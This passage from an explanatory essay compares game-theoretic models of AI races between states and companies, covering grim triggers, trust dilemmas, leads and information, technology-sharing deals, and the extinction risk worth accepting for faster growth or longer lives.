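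It is unclear whether racing or holding back brings the larger return in practice. A state that races may get better products to market sooner and attract more investment and talent. But racing is expensive, and money spent on the largest possible training run can't be spent on using existing AI in hospitals and factories. Abraham and colleagues also mention that minor accidents could turn the public against AI and stall a hasty developer. The balance may differ between countries and change over time, so cooperation is not necessarily easier when AGI is far off.

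The expected wait also affects what a state should do if its rival is racing. As in the single-choice game, the shared loss then makes no difference. Racing still improves the state's expected AGI payoff by 16, but it may lower its income in the meantime. Suppose the loss is 10 and care earns 1 a year more whatever the rival does. If the expected wait is below 7 years, both states race. Between 7 and 17 years, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Above 17 years, each state does better by holding back even if its rival races, so neither has to trust the other. If care instead earns 1 a year less and the loss is 20, a longer wait favors racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable below 5 years, and above 5 years each state races whatever the other does.

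### The threat of permanent retaliation

States can change strategy over time, and Abraham and colleagues also consider the grim trigger, a threat to race permanently once the rival has raced. Suppose the shared loss is 10, and a state gets 5 a year if both hold back, 3 if both race and 7 if it races alone. Without the threat, restraint fails however far off AGI is, because racing alone is better both before AGI and when it arrives.

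If its rival threatens to race in response, a state considering racing has to weigh one year of gains against the losses that follow. If AGI arrives in that first year, the state gains 6. If AGI does not arrive, the state gains 2 in extra income, but its rival then starts racing too. From then on, the state's expected payoff from AGI is 50 instead of 60, and it earns 2 less in each further year of waiting.

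If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving each year, racing brings an expected gain of 4 and an expected loss of 6, so the state holds back. At 80 per cent, the expected gain rises to 5.2 and the expected loss falls to 2.1, so the state races. The gain and loss are equal when the yearly chance is about 61 per cent, which means an expected wait of 1.6 years. Racing is more attractive when AGI is imminent because the game will probably end before the rival can retaliate.

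A longer wait does not always strengthen the threat. The example assumed that two racing states each earn less than two careful ones, but the racing states might well earn more, since both would have better AI sooner. If the return to mutual racing is 6 instead of 3, the threat works only when the expected wait is between about 1.8 and 8.2 years. Beyond that, the extra income from mutual racing offsets too much of the punishment. With an expected wait of more than 11 years, both states would prefer to race. Abraham and colleagues therefore require C to exceed D when they claim that a high enough p makes long-term cooperation possible.

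Grim triggers in general also have a credibility problem. Once one state has cheated, both would be better off forgiving the breach than racing until AGI arrives, and a state that expects forgiveness has less reason to fear retaliation. If the threat is fully credible, a false alarm could start a race that neither side wants. Real governments would probably prefer a milder threat, such as racing for a limited period, which deters less but does less harm if triggered by mistake.

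### If racing brings AGI sooner

In the RAND model, racing changes who reaches AGI first and how dangerous the result is, but not when AGI arrives, which is odd for a model of a race. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of arrival may change as technology advances, and it would presumably also depend on what the states do.

Suppose the expected wait for AGI is ten years if both states hold back, and one state can cut it to five by racing. With the same payoffs as before, mutual restraint is worth 105 to each state (60 from AGI plus nine years of income at 5 a year). Racing alone is worth 94 (66 from AGI plus four years of income at 7 a year). Restraint is now stable without any threat, which was never the case when racing left the date unchanged. A state that races loses five years of income, and its higher income in the remaining years doesn't make up for them.

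That result depends on treating a payoff in ten years as equal to the same payoff today. If the states discount the future by 5 per cent a year, mutual restraint is worth 72 and racing alone is worth 78, so racing is again the better choice. At 2 per cent, restraint is worth slightly more than racing, 89 compared with 87. If racing brings AGI forward, an impatient government has a reason to race that the RAND equations leave out.

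Leaving out discounting doesn't change the condition for restraint if racing doesn't affect the date, each state keeps to one strategy, and the chance of arrival is constant. Every year then offers the same mix of a possible AGI payoff and a possible interim return, and discounting shrinks both in the same proportion. But discounting does weaken the threat of retaliation, because a state gains from cheating now and is punished later. At 5 per cent a year, the smallest p at which the threat works rises from 0.39 to 0.41. At 30 per cent it is 0.58. If a leader values next year only half as much as this one, perhaps because he has an even chance of losing office, the threat fails however long the wait.

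A chance of arrival that rises over time can do more damage to cooperation. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year before a certain breakthrough and a 70 per cent chance each year afterwards, then with the original retaliation payoffs, restraint fails once the breakthrough happens. If everyone knows that the breakthrough will come in 2035, restraint fails in every earlier year too, as it does in a game with a known last round. If nobody knows the date and the breakthrough has a one-in-ten chance of happening each year, the threat of retaliation maintains restraint until the breakthrough happens.

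Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse a race between two companies in which speed, danger and discounting are connected. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to develop AI. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of the threshold, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. This risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

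Fudenberg and Koh's model has no arrival date, because capability grows smoothly and only a disaster ends the game. The companies' incentives depend on how the overall risk from racing compares with the growth that a company gives up by slowing to the pace of safety. When the risk is low, the companies can't sustain permanent restraint. When it is intermediate, permanent racing is stable, but so is what the paper calls pacing, in which both companies keep level with the safety threshold. When the risk is high, pacing remains stable but permanent racing does not, because the leading company would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Suppose a company's profits grow at a rate of 2 from its own development and shrink at a rate of 1 from its rival's, and safety advances at half the top speed of AI. The boundaries between low, intermediate and high risk are then 0.5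 and 1.

Fudenberg and Koh find that patience favours restraint if the danger grows as the race goes on, because a patient company gives more weight to later dangers. Faster progress on safety also favours restraint, even though it makes racing safer too, because a company that keeps pace with safety then gives up less growth.

### One winner, one danger and one set of beliefs

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one state develops AGI and the other adopts it. If the second state could soon build its own, it would lose less by being second. Raising the second state's payoff from 20 to 60 reduces what a state gains by racing alone from 16 to 8. A shared loss of 10 is then enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If the second state could learn so much from the first that it ended up ahead, each might prefer its rival to go first.

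They also assume that somebody will eventually succeed. In the repeated game, a chance that AGI is impossible has much the same effect as a longer wait, so it could help or hurt restraint. The effect is clearer in Roussel and colleagues' model, which has no interim returns. There, moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built makes a pause rational under more conditions, because a state can't be sure that a sprint would succeed.

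Another assumption is that the danger is the same whether one state races or both do. Suppose one racing state brings a loss of 10 and two bring a loss of 30. A state that races alone then expects 66, compared with 60 under mutual restraint. But if its rival is already racing, it expects 34 by holding back and only 30 by joining in. This is a game of chicken, in which the stable outcomes are those where one state races and the other holds back. Each state would want to look as though it could not be stopped, and both might end up racing by mistake. Abraham and colleagues regard chicken as unrealistic within their model, but this one change, which they list as a possible extension, is enough to produce it.

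The danger could also build up while the states race, instead of appearing only when AGI arrives. If each year of racing alone brings an expected loss of 3 from misuse or accidents, a racer's yearly return falls from 7 to 4, which is less than the 5 it would earn under mutual restraint. Restraint is then stable, even without retaliation, if the expected wait for AGI is more than seven years. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology, and suggests that they could create conditions for cooperation.

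Both states in the RAND model agree on the payoffs and the chance of arrival. Suppose instead that State 1 puts the shared loss at 10, State 2 puts it at 20, and each knows the other's estimate. State 1's lower estimate is then enough to make both states race. State 1 will race whatever State 2 does. State 2 would prefer mutual restraint, but it expects 24 if it holds back alone and 40 if it also races.

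The same thing can happen when governments disagree about timelines. Suppose one government expects AGI in four years and the other in ten. Where restraint requires an expected wait of more than seven years, the government expecting four would race and the other would follow. Where restraint requires an expected wait of less than five years, the government expecting ten would start the race. Persuading one government that AGI is near, or far away, therefore does little for cooperation unless the other agrees.

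States may also be unsure whether a rival would ever stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can stop developing AI only once, and permanently. Each suspects that the other might be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both possible. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Inspections that speed up detection can at first make things worse at intermediate levels of trust, because each company is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

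### The case for a trust dilemma

Some writers think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model, as in the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a fuller argument in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called a coordination game.

They grant two assumptions that advocates of racing make, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that saw such an advantage coming would have reason to attack first. For the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, which would leave very little time to work out how to control it. And whoever controlled the system could dominate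 their own country as well as others, so an American victory might end American democracy. They conclude that a state that understood these dangers would race only if it expected its rival to race.

Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 if both race. If we read the other payoffs to fit their definition of a trust dilemma, a state gets 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. In the RAND game with a shared loss of 20, that chance has to be above 80 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 11 per cent would require a shared loss of 144, more than the value of winning.

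Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how bad an average race would be. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that a decisive advantage would make it more likely and more harmful. That is plausible, but such an advantage would also make winning more valuable and losing worse. Both sides of the RAND inequality grow, and the assumptions alone do not show which grows faster.

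In another example in their paper, the United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about survival would go ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would too. The example leaves out the dangers of war and of concentrated power at home. If those raised the total risk of racing to 50 per cent, a 50 per cent chance of Chinese restraint would be enough.

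Katzke and Futerman rely on verification to give states the confidence they need. They think even very imperfect verification could be enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. They draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance usually reveal other military secrets too. This problem is worst when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and when it is used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect arms control for AI in general to fail.

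Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about monitoring superintelligence, which would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and would not yet be part of the economy. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. A company might also come close to superintelligence while building ordinary commercial products. Inspectors would then have to monitor AI in general, which Katzke and Futerman consider unlikely to succeed.

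Speed of detection matters as well as accuracy, and a shorter expected wait requires faster detection. The retaliation example assumed that a rival notices cheating within a year, so the threat works if the expected wait is above 1.6 years. The wait has to be above 2.8 years if cheating goes unnoticed for two years, and above 5.4 if it goes unnoticed for four.

The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a similar result. When companies can see each other's progress immediately, the threat of a permanent race is enough to sustain restraint at intermediate levels of risk. When progress is hidden at first, a company can build a lead in secret and keep it after its rival responds, so restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. Detection has to be faster when racing seems less dangerous. With the growth rates used earlier, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk whenever AI is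 ahead of safety, the longest delay that still allows restraint is about seven times as long at a risk of 0.9 as at 0.6.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within AI companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on the companies' unreleased systems. Under a similar arrangement between the United States and China, each government would let the other's inspectors, or a third party that both trusted, into its leading laboratories.

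## How the distance to the finish and the size of the lead matter

Most of the calculations so far assumed that AGI is equally likely to arrive every year and that neither state is ahead. In practice, developers may have some idea of how much work remains, and one of them usually leads. Models that include these factors generally show that a race becomes more dangerous when the finish looks close, but their results differ on whether a large lead makes the race safer.

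### A race with a set number of steps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race for supremacy in some field of AI as W development steps. A careful developer completes one step per round. A developer that skips safety work avoids its cost and moves s times as fast, so if s is 1.5, it finishes a 90-step race in 60 rounds. Each round, rivals share a small income in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Skipping safety risks an accident that wipes out everything the developer has earned. Others may also discover the unsafe work in any round, in which case the developer earns nothing for that round.

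Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to model developers that imitate successful strategies instead of calculating their best move. The model has 100 developers that race in pairs. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and some start out safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. Occasionally, a developer compares its average earnings per round with another's. The better the other has done, the more likely the developer is to adopt its strategy. Developers also sometimes try a strategy at random.

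The result depends on whether the prize, divided by the race's W steps, is larger than the income from a single round. In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and the income is 4 a round. The prize is worth 100 per step in a 100-step race, so it matters far more than the income, but it hardly matters in a million-step race, where it is worth 0.01 per step.

The table shows what each developer can expect per round in the 100-step race when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. It ignores the small income.

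| Chance of an accident | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |

When the chance of an accident is 20 per cent, unsafe work spreads and raises everyone's earnings, so enforcing safety would lower them. At 60 per cent, unsafe work still spreads, but developers face a prisoner's dilemma in which all would earn more if all worked safely, so regulation helps. At 90 per cent, developers work safely without regulation. Regulation therefore helps when the chance of an accident is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or between 33 and 78 per cent when s = 1.5. This range widens when more than two developers compete, because a larger group is more likely to include one that works unsafely.

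In a very long race, safe and conditionally safe developers come to dominate even when the chance of an accident is 60 per cent. This fits the RAND model's finding that a long wait favours restraint if careful developers earn more in the meantime. They do in this case, because an accident would probably destroy whatever an unsafe developer had earned.

Regulation can also do harm in a long race. If the chance of an accident is 20 per cent and inspectors catch unsafe work half the time, two safe developers each earn 1 per round, while two unsafe ones would each earn 1.2. Safe work still spreads, because an unsafe developer keeps losing its income to safe rivals. Without inspections, unsafe work would spread and each developer would earn 1.6. Han and colleagues therefore recommend less monitoring in such cases, and even encouraging developers to take risks.

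That advice depends on their measure of welfare, the developers' average earnings. They checked that the results for short races hold when an accident hurts all the racers, but they don't count harm to anyone outside the race. Because they measure earnings per round, finishing sooner is also valuable in itself, so two reckless developers can each earn more per round than two careful ones while sharing the same prize. Imitation also suits an industry of many firms better than a contest between two governments, which can't watch dozens of other races before choosing.

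### What rivals know about the gap

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the gap between competitors in capability rather than time, and leave out the distance to the finish. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team values a rival's success as much as its own when e is 0 and considers it as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

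Suppose two teams know each other's capability, one leads by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. The leader would like to be perfectly safe, but the laggard could then win by being less safe. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.6, where the laggard no longer gains by overtaking. To win, the laggard would have to cut its safety to 0.3, so winning would be worth at most 0.3, the same as letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5). In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the teams are exactly level, neither takes any precautions.

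Armstrong and his co-authors compare this with cases where the teams know less. The table applies their formulas to two teams. Cutting corners can raise a team's score by at most 1, so a larger μ means that capability matters more by comparison.

| Enmity | Highest possible capability (μ) | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
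| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. The third row shows why knowledge of a rival can be dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is below 2, so the winner is a risk-taker only if both teams are below 2, which has a 25 per cent chance. When the teams know each other's capability, the leader takes risks whenever the gap is smaller than 1, which has a 44 per cent chance. Two strong teams that would each have been careful start to race once they find out how close they are. In the fourth row, where enmity is low and there is little difference in capability, learning about the rival instead reduces risk-taking compared with knowing only one's own capability.

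Armstrong and his co-authors thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. If developers learn where they stand as the finish approaches, the danger rises just when their systems become powerful.

The model also assumes that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this by adding luck. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a higher score improves a state's chance of winning. If decisiveness is 1, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 per cent of the time, and if it is 20, the same state wins 88 per cent of the time. Low decisiveness makes states more careful, because cutting corners gains them so little. Low decisiveness also reverses the result about information. In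 the paper's main example, if decisiveness is below about 6, the race is safer when states know their rival's capability than when they know only their own. At a decisiveness of 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, and their main historical evidence is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work. The United States spent heavily on the Manhattan Project and went ahead with the first test in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was very unlikely. The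 sequence fits the theory, but the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which could explain the secrecy and haste even if decisiveness had not changed.

### When the leader can afford to pause

Roussel and colleagues start from the Armstrong model but allow only two policies, pausing and racing. They also let a catastrophe be worse than defeat. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control of superintelligence lowers each state's payoff by C, which can be larger than 1. The last two variables are the capability gap and a measure of uncertainty, σ, which determines how often the state that is behind wins by luck.

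Roussel and colleagues assume that only a winner that raced can lose control. They base their 15 per cent risk of this on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. Those answers were about advanced AI in general and didn't compare racing with pausing, so the 15 per cent is a plausible assumption rather than a measurement. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in May 2026.

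The model has four possible outcomes. In "Preemption" both states race. In "Safe Harmony" both pause, whatever they expect of each other. "Trust" is the coordination game. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races. The table shows how high C has to be for each outcome, according to the paper's formulas, if the winner takes everything (W = 1).

| | Level, σ = 0.1 | Level, σ = 0.2 | Lead of 0.2, σ = 0.1 | Lead of 0.2, σ = 0.2 |
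|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | below 1.6 | below 0.8 | below 1.4 | below 0.7 |
| Subversion | never | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | 0.8 to 2.2 | never | never |
| Safe Harmony | above 8.9 | above 2.2 | above 3.6 | above 1.6 |

With a lead of 0.2 and σ at 0.1, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both states make the same choice. If it pauses while the laggard races, it still wins 62 per cent of the time, so pausing can be worthwhile for it even when the danger is fairly low. Racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, and the laggard would have to fear catastrophe much more than the leader does before it would pause.

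A lead therefore has mixed effects on a mutual pause. Two states that are level can both pause once C is above 1.6 if they trust each other, but without trust C has to be above 8.9. When one state leads by 0.2, a mutual pause requires C to be above 3.6, but it doesn't require trust, because the laggard knows the leader would pause anyway.

The thresholds also depend on the assumed 15 per cent risk from racing. If the risk is 5 per cent, two level states with σ at 0.1 can agree to pause only when C is above 2.9, but if it is 30 per cent, a C of 0.6 is enough. Another strong assumption is that a pause removes all the danger. A government that expected a pause to remove only half of it would have less reason to accept one.

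### Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible

In the table, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers every threshold. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, so they think such doubt favours a pause. In their equations, however, the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always builds it. σ therefore measures how much luck determines which state wins. More luck weakens the incentive to race because speed improves a state's chances less. If two states are level and only one races, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 per cent when σ is 0.1, but only to 68 per cent when σ is 0.2.

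Serious doubt about whether superintelligence is possible can also favour a pause, because a state that races towards something impossible wastes its money. Suppose two states are level, σ is 0.1 and C is 1. Racing alone then raises a state's expected payoff by 0.07, so racing is still worthwhile if it also costs 0.05 in money. But if the state thinks there is only an even chance that superintelligence is possible, the expected gain falls to about 0.04, which is less than the cost, and the state prefers to pause. Without that cost, doubt would reduce the expected prize and the expected danger equally and would not change the decision.

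A leader could therefore encourage restraint by spreading doubt about the technology, whether or not it was sincere. A dramatic public success would have the opposite effect. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the United States, which had been in no hurry, launched its own within four months.

### Trading technology for restraint

The state in the lead could offer its rival something in return for stopping. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models such a deal. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

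In the model, each state has a stock of AI discoveries, and the leader starts with more. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both sides. Discoveries bring income, and a state earns more from one that its rival lacks. Any new discovery by the most advanced state might be transformative AI, which ends the race.

Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The laggard gives up its chance of being first but gets proven technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader gives up some income but secures its win and avoids the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused.

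In one example, research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative AI. The winner gains 1 in every later period and the loser loses 4. A laggard only one discovery behind refuses the deal because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader refuses because it will probably win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Both accept only when the gap is two.

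The upper limit on the gap depends on how much ordinary AI earns. If it earns little, a laggard that falls far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If it earns more, even a laggard that can't win keeps researching for the income, and the leader has to be worried enough to offer it something to stop. If it earns more still, no deal is possible, whatever the gap. Profitable AI products could therefore make this kind of restraint harder, however far off transformative AI is.

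A distant finish otherwise helps the deal hold, because the laggard can expect to receive technology for a long time. A distant finish also makes secret research less tempting. In a version of the model where the leader can't observe the laggard's research at all, the deal can still hold if transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are very damaging.

Paying the laggard in cash works less well than sharing technology with it. While the laggard did no research, the gap would grow until the leader no longer feared the laggard and stopped paying. A laggard that expected this would start racing earlier, so a leader that anticipated the laggard's response might never begin to pay. Shared technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

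Two of these results contradict the earlier models. In the Armstrong model, a larger loss from coming second makes the race more dangerous, and so does a larger winner's advantage in the model of Roussel and colleagues. In Stafford and Trager's example, however, cutting the loser's penalty from 4 to 1 makes a deal impossible at any gap. Their leader can respond to the fear of losing by offering a bargain, whereas in the other two models it can only hurry or pause. Information is also more useful when states can bargain, because they can use it to check that the other side is keeping its promise. Armstrong's teams make no promises, so they can use information about each other only to decide how much to skimp on safety.

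Stafford and Trager's main precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many countries objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. The final treaty of 1968 also promised access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

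Researchers dispute how much the exchange contributed. Dane Swango, who has studied the negotiations, denies that the United States saw the treaty as a bargain of this kind, and some research suggests that civilian nuclear help made countries more likely to seek weapons. The countries that signed also knew what they were accepting, because the two superpowers already had the bomb. But a state that took the AI deal would have to let its rival reach transformative AI first without knowing what the rival would do with it.

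### Whether the laggard should stop first

The leader seems best placed to pause, since it can use up its lead and still finish first. A one-year lead allows only about one year of extra safety work, so if the work takes three years, the leader also needs the laggard to slow down.

The laggard has a reason to stop first, because a state that is going to lose anyway is better off losing to a careful winner. In the Armstrong model, suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8. The leader's safety is then 0.25, which means a 75 per cent chance of disaster, and the laggard's expected payoff is 0.05. If the laggard withdraws permanently and the leader can see that it has, the leader no longer needs to sacrifice safety for speed. The chance of disaster falls to zero, and the laggard's expected payoff rises to 0.2. If enmity is 1, the laggard gains nothing by withdrawing, because it considers the leader's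 victory as bad as a disaster.

The model of Roussel and colleagues shows why the laggard's withdrawal has to be hard to reverse. With a lead of 0.2, σ at 0.1 and C at 1, both states race and the laggard's expected payoff is −0.05. If the laggard pauses first, the leader prefers to pause as well, and the laggard's expected payoff rises to 0.12. But once the leader has paused, the laggard could raise its payoff to 0.26 by starting again. A leader that expects this will keep racing, so a promise to stay paused is not enough. The laggard would have to do something like dismantle its largest data centres, and few governments would do that to reassure a rival.

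There is some evidence that people who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between moving one step safely and one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward but added to the chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers expected more caution at a maximum of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but found no difference. In further analysis, the odds of a participant moving unsafely were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just done so.

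The result about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, participants who were ahead tended to play more safely, but this was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for their first move. For participants who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimate was in the opposite direction. Setbacks also hurt only the person who took the risk, so the experiment can't show whether someone who is behind would hold back to avoid a shared disaster.

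States that think they are behind have sometimes sped up. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built intercontinental missiles as fast as it could, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the many countries that have stayed out of the nuclear arms race, in which the size of the gap is plain to everyone. The comparison is imperfect, since the United States was rich enough to catch up and most of those countries were not.

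The effect of a lead also depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) concludes that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Between bitter enemies, a wider gap can instead make the race more dangerous, because the laggard is willing to gamble to avoid defeat.

Whether a large lead makes a race safer therefore depends mainly on what the laggard could still gain by continuing. In the Armstrong model, a laggard that is far enough behind gains nothing, because the leader is certain to win. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it could still win by luck, and in Stafford and Trager's, it can earn money from ordinary AI whether it wins or not. If one unexpected idea could put a laggard in front, or if its AI industry is profitable anyway, it has little reason to stop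 just because its rival is ahead.

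## Deploying now or waiting

Even a state without rivals would have to decide when to deploy a powerful AI system. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer. But until the state deploys it, its people go without the income and medical treatments the system could bring, and some die of diseases it might have cured. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much danger is worth accepting to avoid these losses.

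### Risking extinction for higher income

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. The growth rate is five times the United States average over the past 150 years, and Jones admits he made up the risk. He asks how long a society should keep such an AI running.

Whether to deploy AI now or wait depends on how much people value staying alive. American estimates typically put a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of about $40,000. One more year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent but brings a 1 per cent chance of losing everything that would have followed. The gain is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption (10 per cent divided by 1 per cent). Today's ratio is about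 six, so the society should switch the AI on, but the ratio rises as people become richer, and they should switch it off when the ratio reaches ten.

If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the ratio rises slowly. It reaches ten only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of one in three. Economists often assume that returns diminish faster than this. If wellbeing is 7 − 1/consumption, with today's consumption set at 1, it can never exceed 7. The ratio then reaches ten when consumption has risen by 57 per cent, so the society stops after four and a half years, having run a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

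The result also depends heavily on the yearly risk. If that risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the AI is worth running only while the ratio is below five. The ratio is already six, so the society should never switch the AI on, whichever formula describes wellbeing.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports the cautious side of this result with models in which the danger grows with the economy. When returns diminish sharply, a planner accepts very little risk of extinction, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

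### Why longer lives justify more risk

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a single risk of extinction at the moment AI is adopted. If humanity survives, either the economy grows by 10 per cent a year instead of 2, or consumption becomes infinite at once. In some versions AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting, first for the formula with a maximum of 7 and then for one in which returns diminish even faster.

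| What AI brings if humanity survives | Highest acceptable risk | If returns diminish faster |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Even infinite wealth justifies little extinction risk, because people who are already well off gain little from more wealth. But an extra year of life adds a full year of wellbeing. Jones says longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change how long people can expect to live.

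At Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year justifies a risk of extinction of up to 25 per cent, even if nobody becomes any richer. A constant level of wellbeing is worth 50 times its yearly amount at the higher death rate and 67 times at the lower one, and a three-in-four chance of 67 is worth about 50.

The kind of benefit a government expects from AI therefore matters more to its decision to deploy or wait than the size of the economic boom. A government that expects mainly growth has a strong reason to wait if the danger is more than a few per cent. One that expects AI to defeat ageing has much less reason to wait, unless waiting would make the AI considerably safer.

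Jones's calculation includes people who are not yet born, although it discounts the future. Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects death rates. With the first formula and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if they halve. The second result is more a consequence of how the model counts people than a recommendation. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean a larger population in every later year, and he adds up everyone's wellbeing.

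He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. He notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

Jones's model also omits the option of waiting while researchers reduce the danger. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. The corrected code shows that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

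### How long to wait for safety

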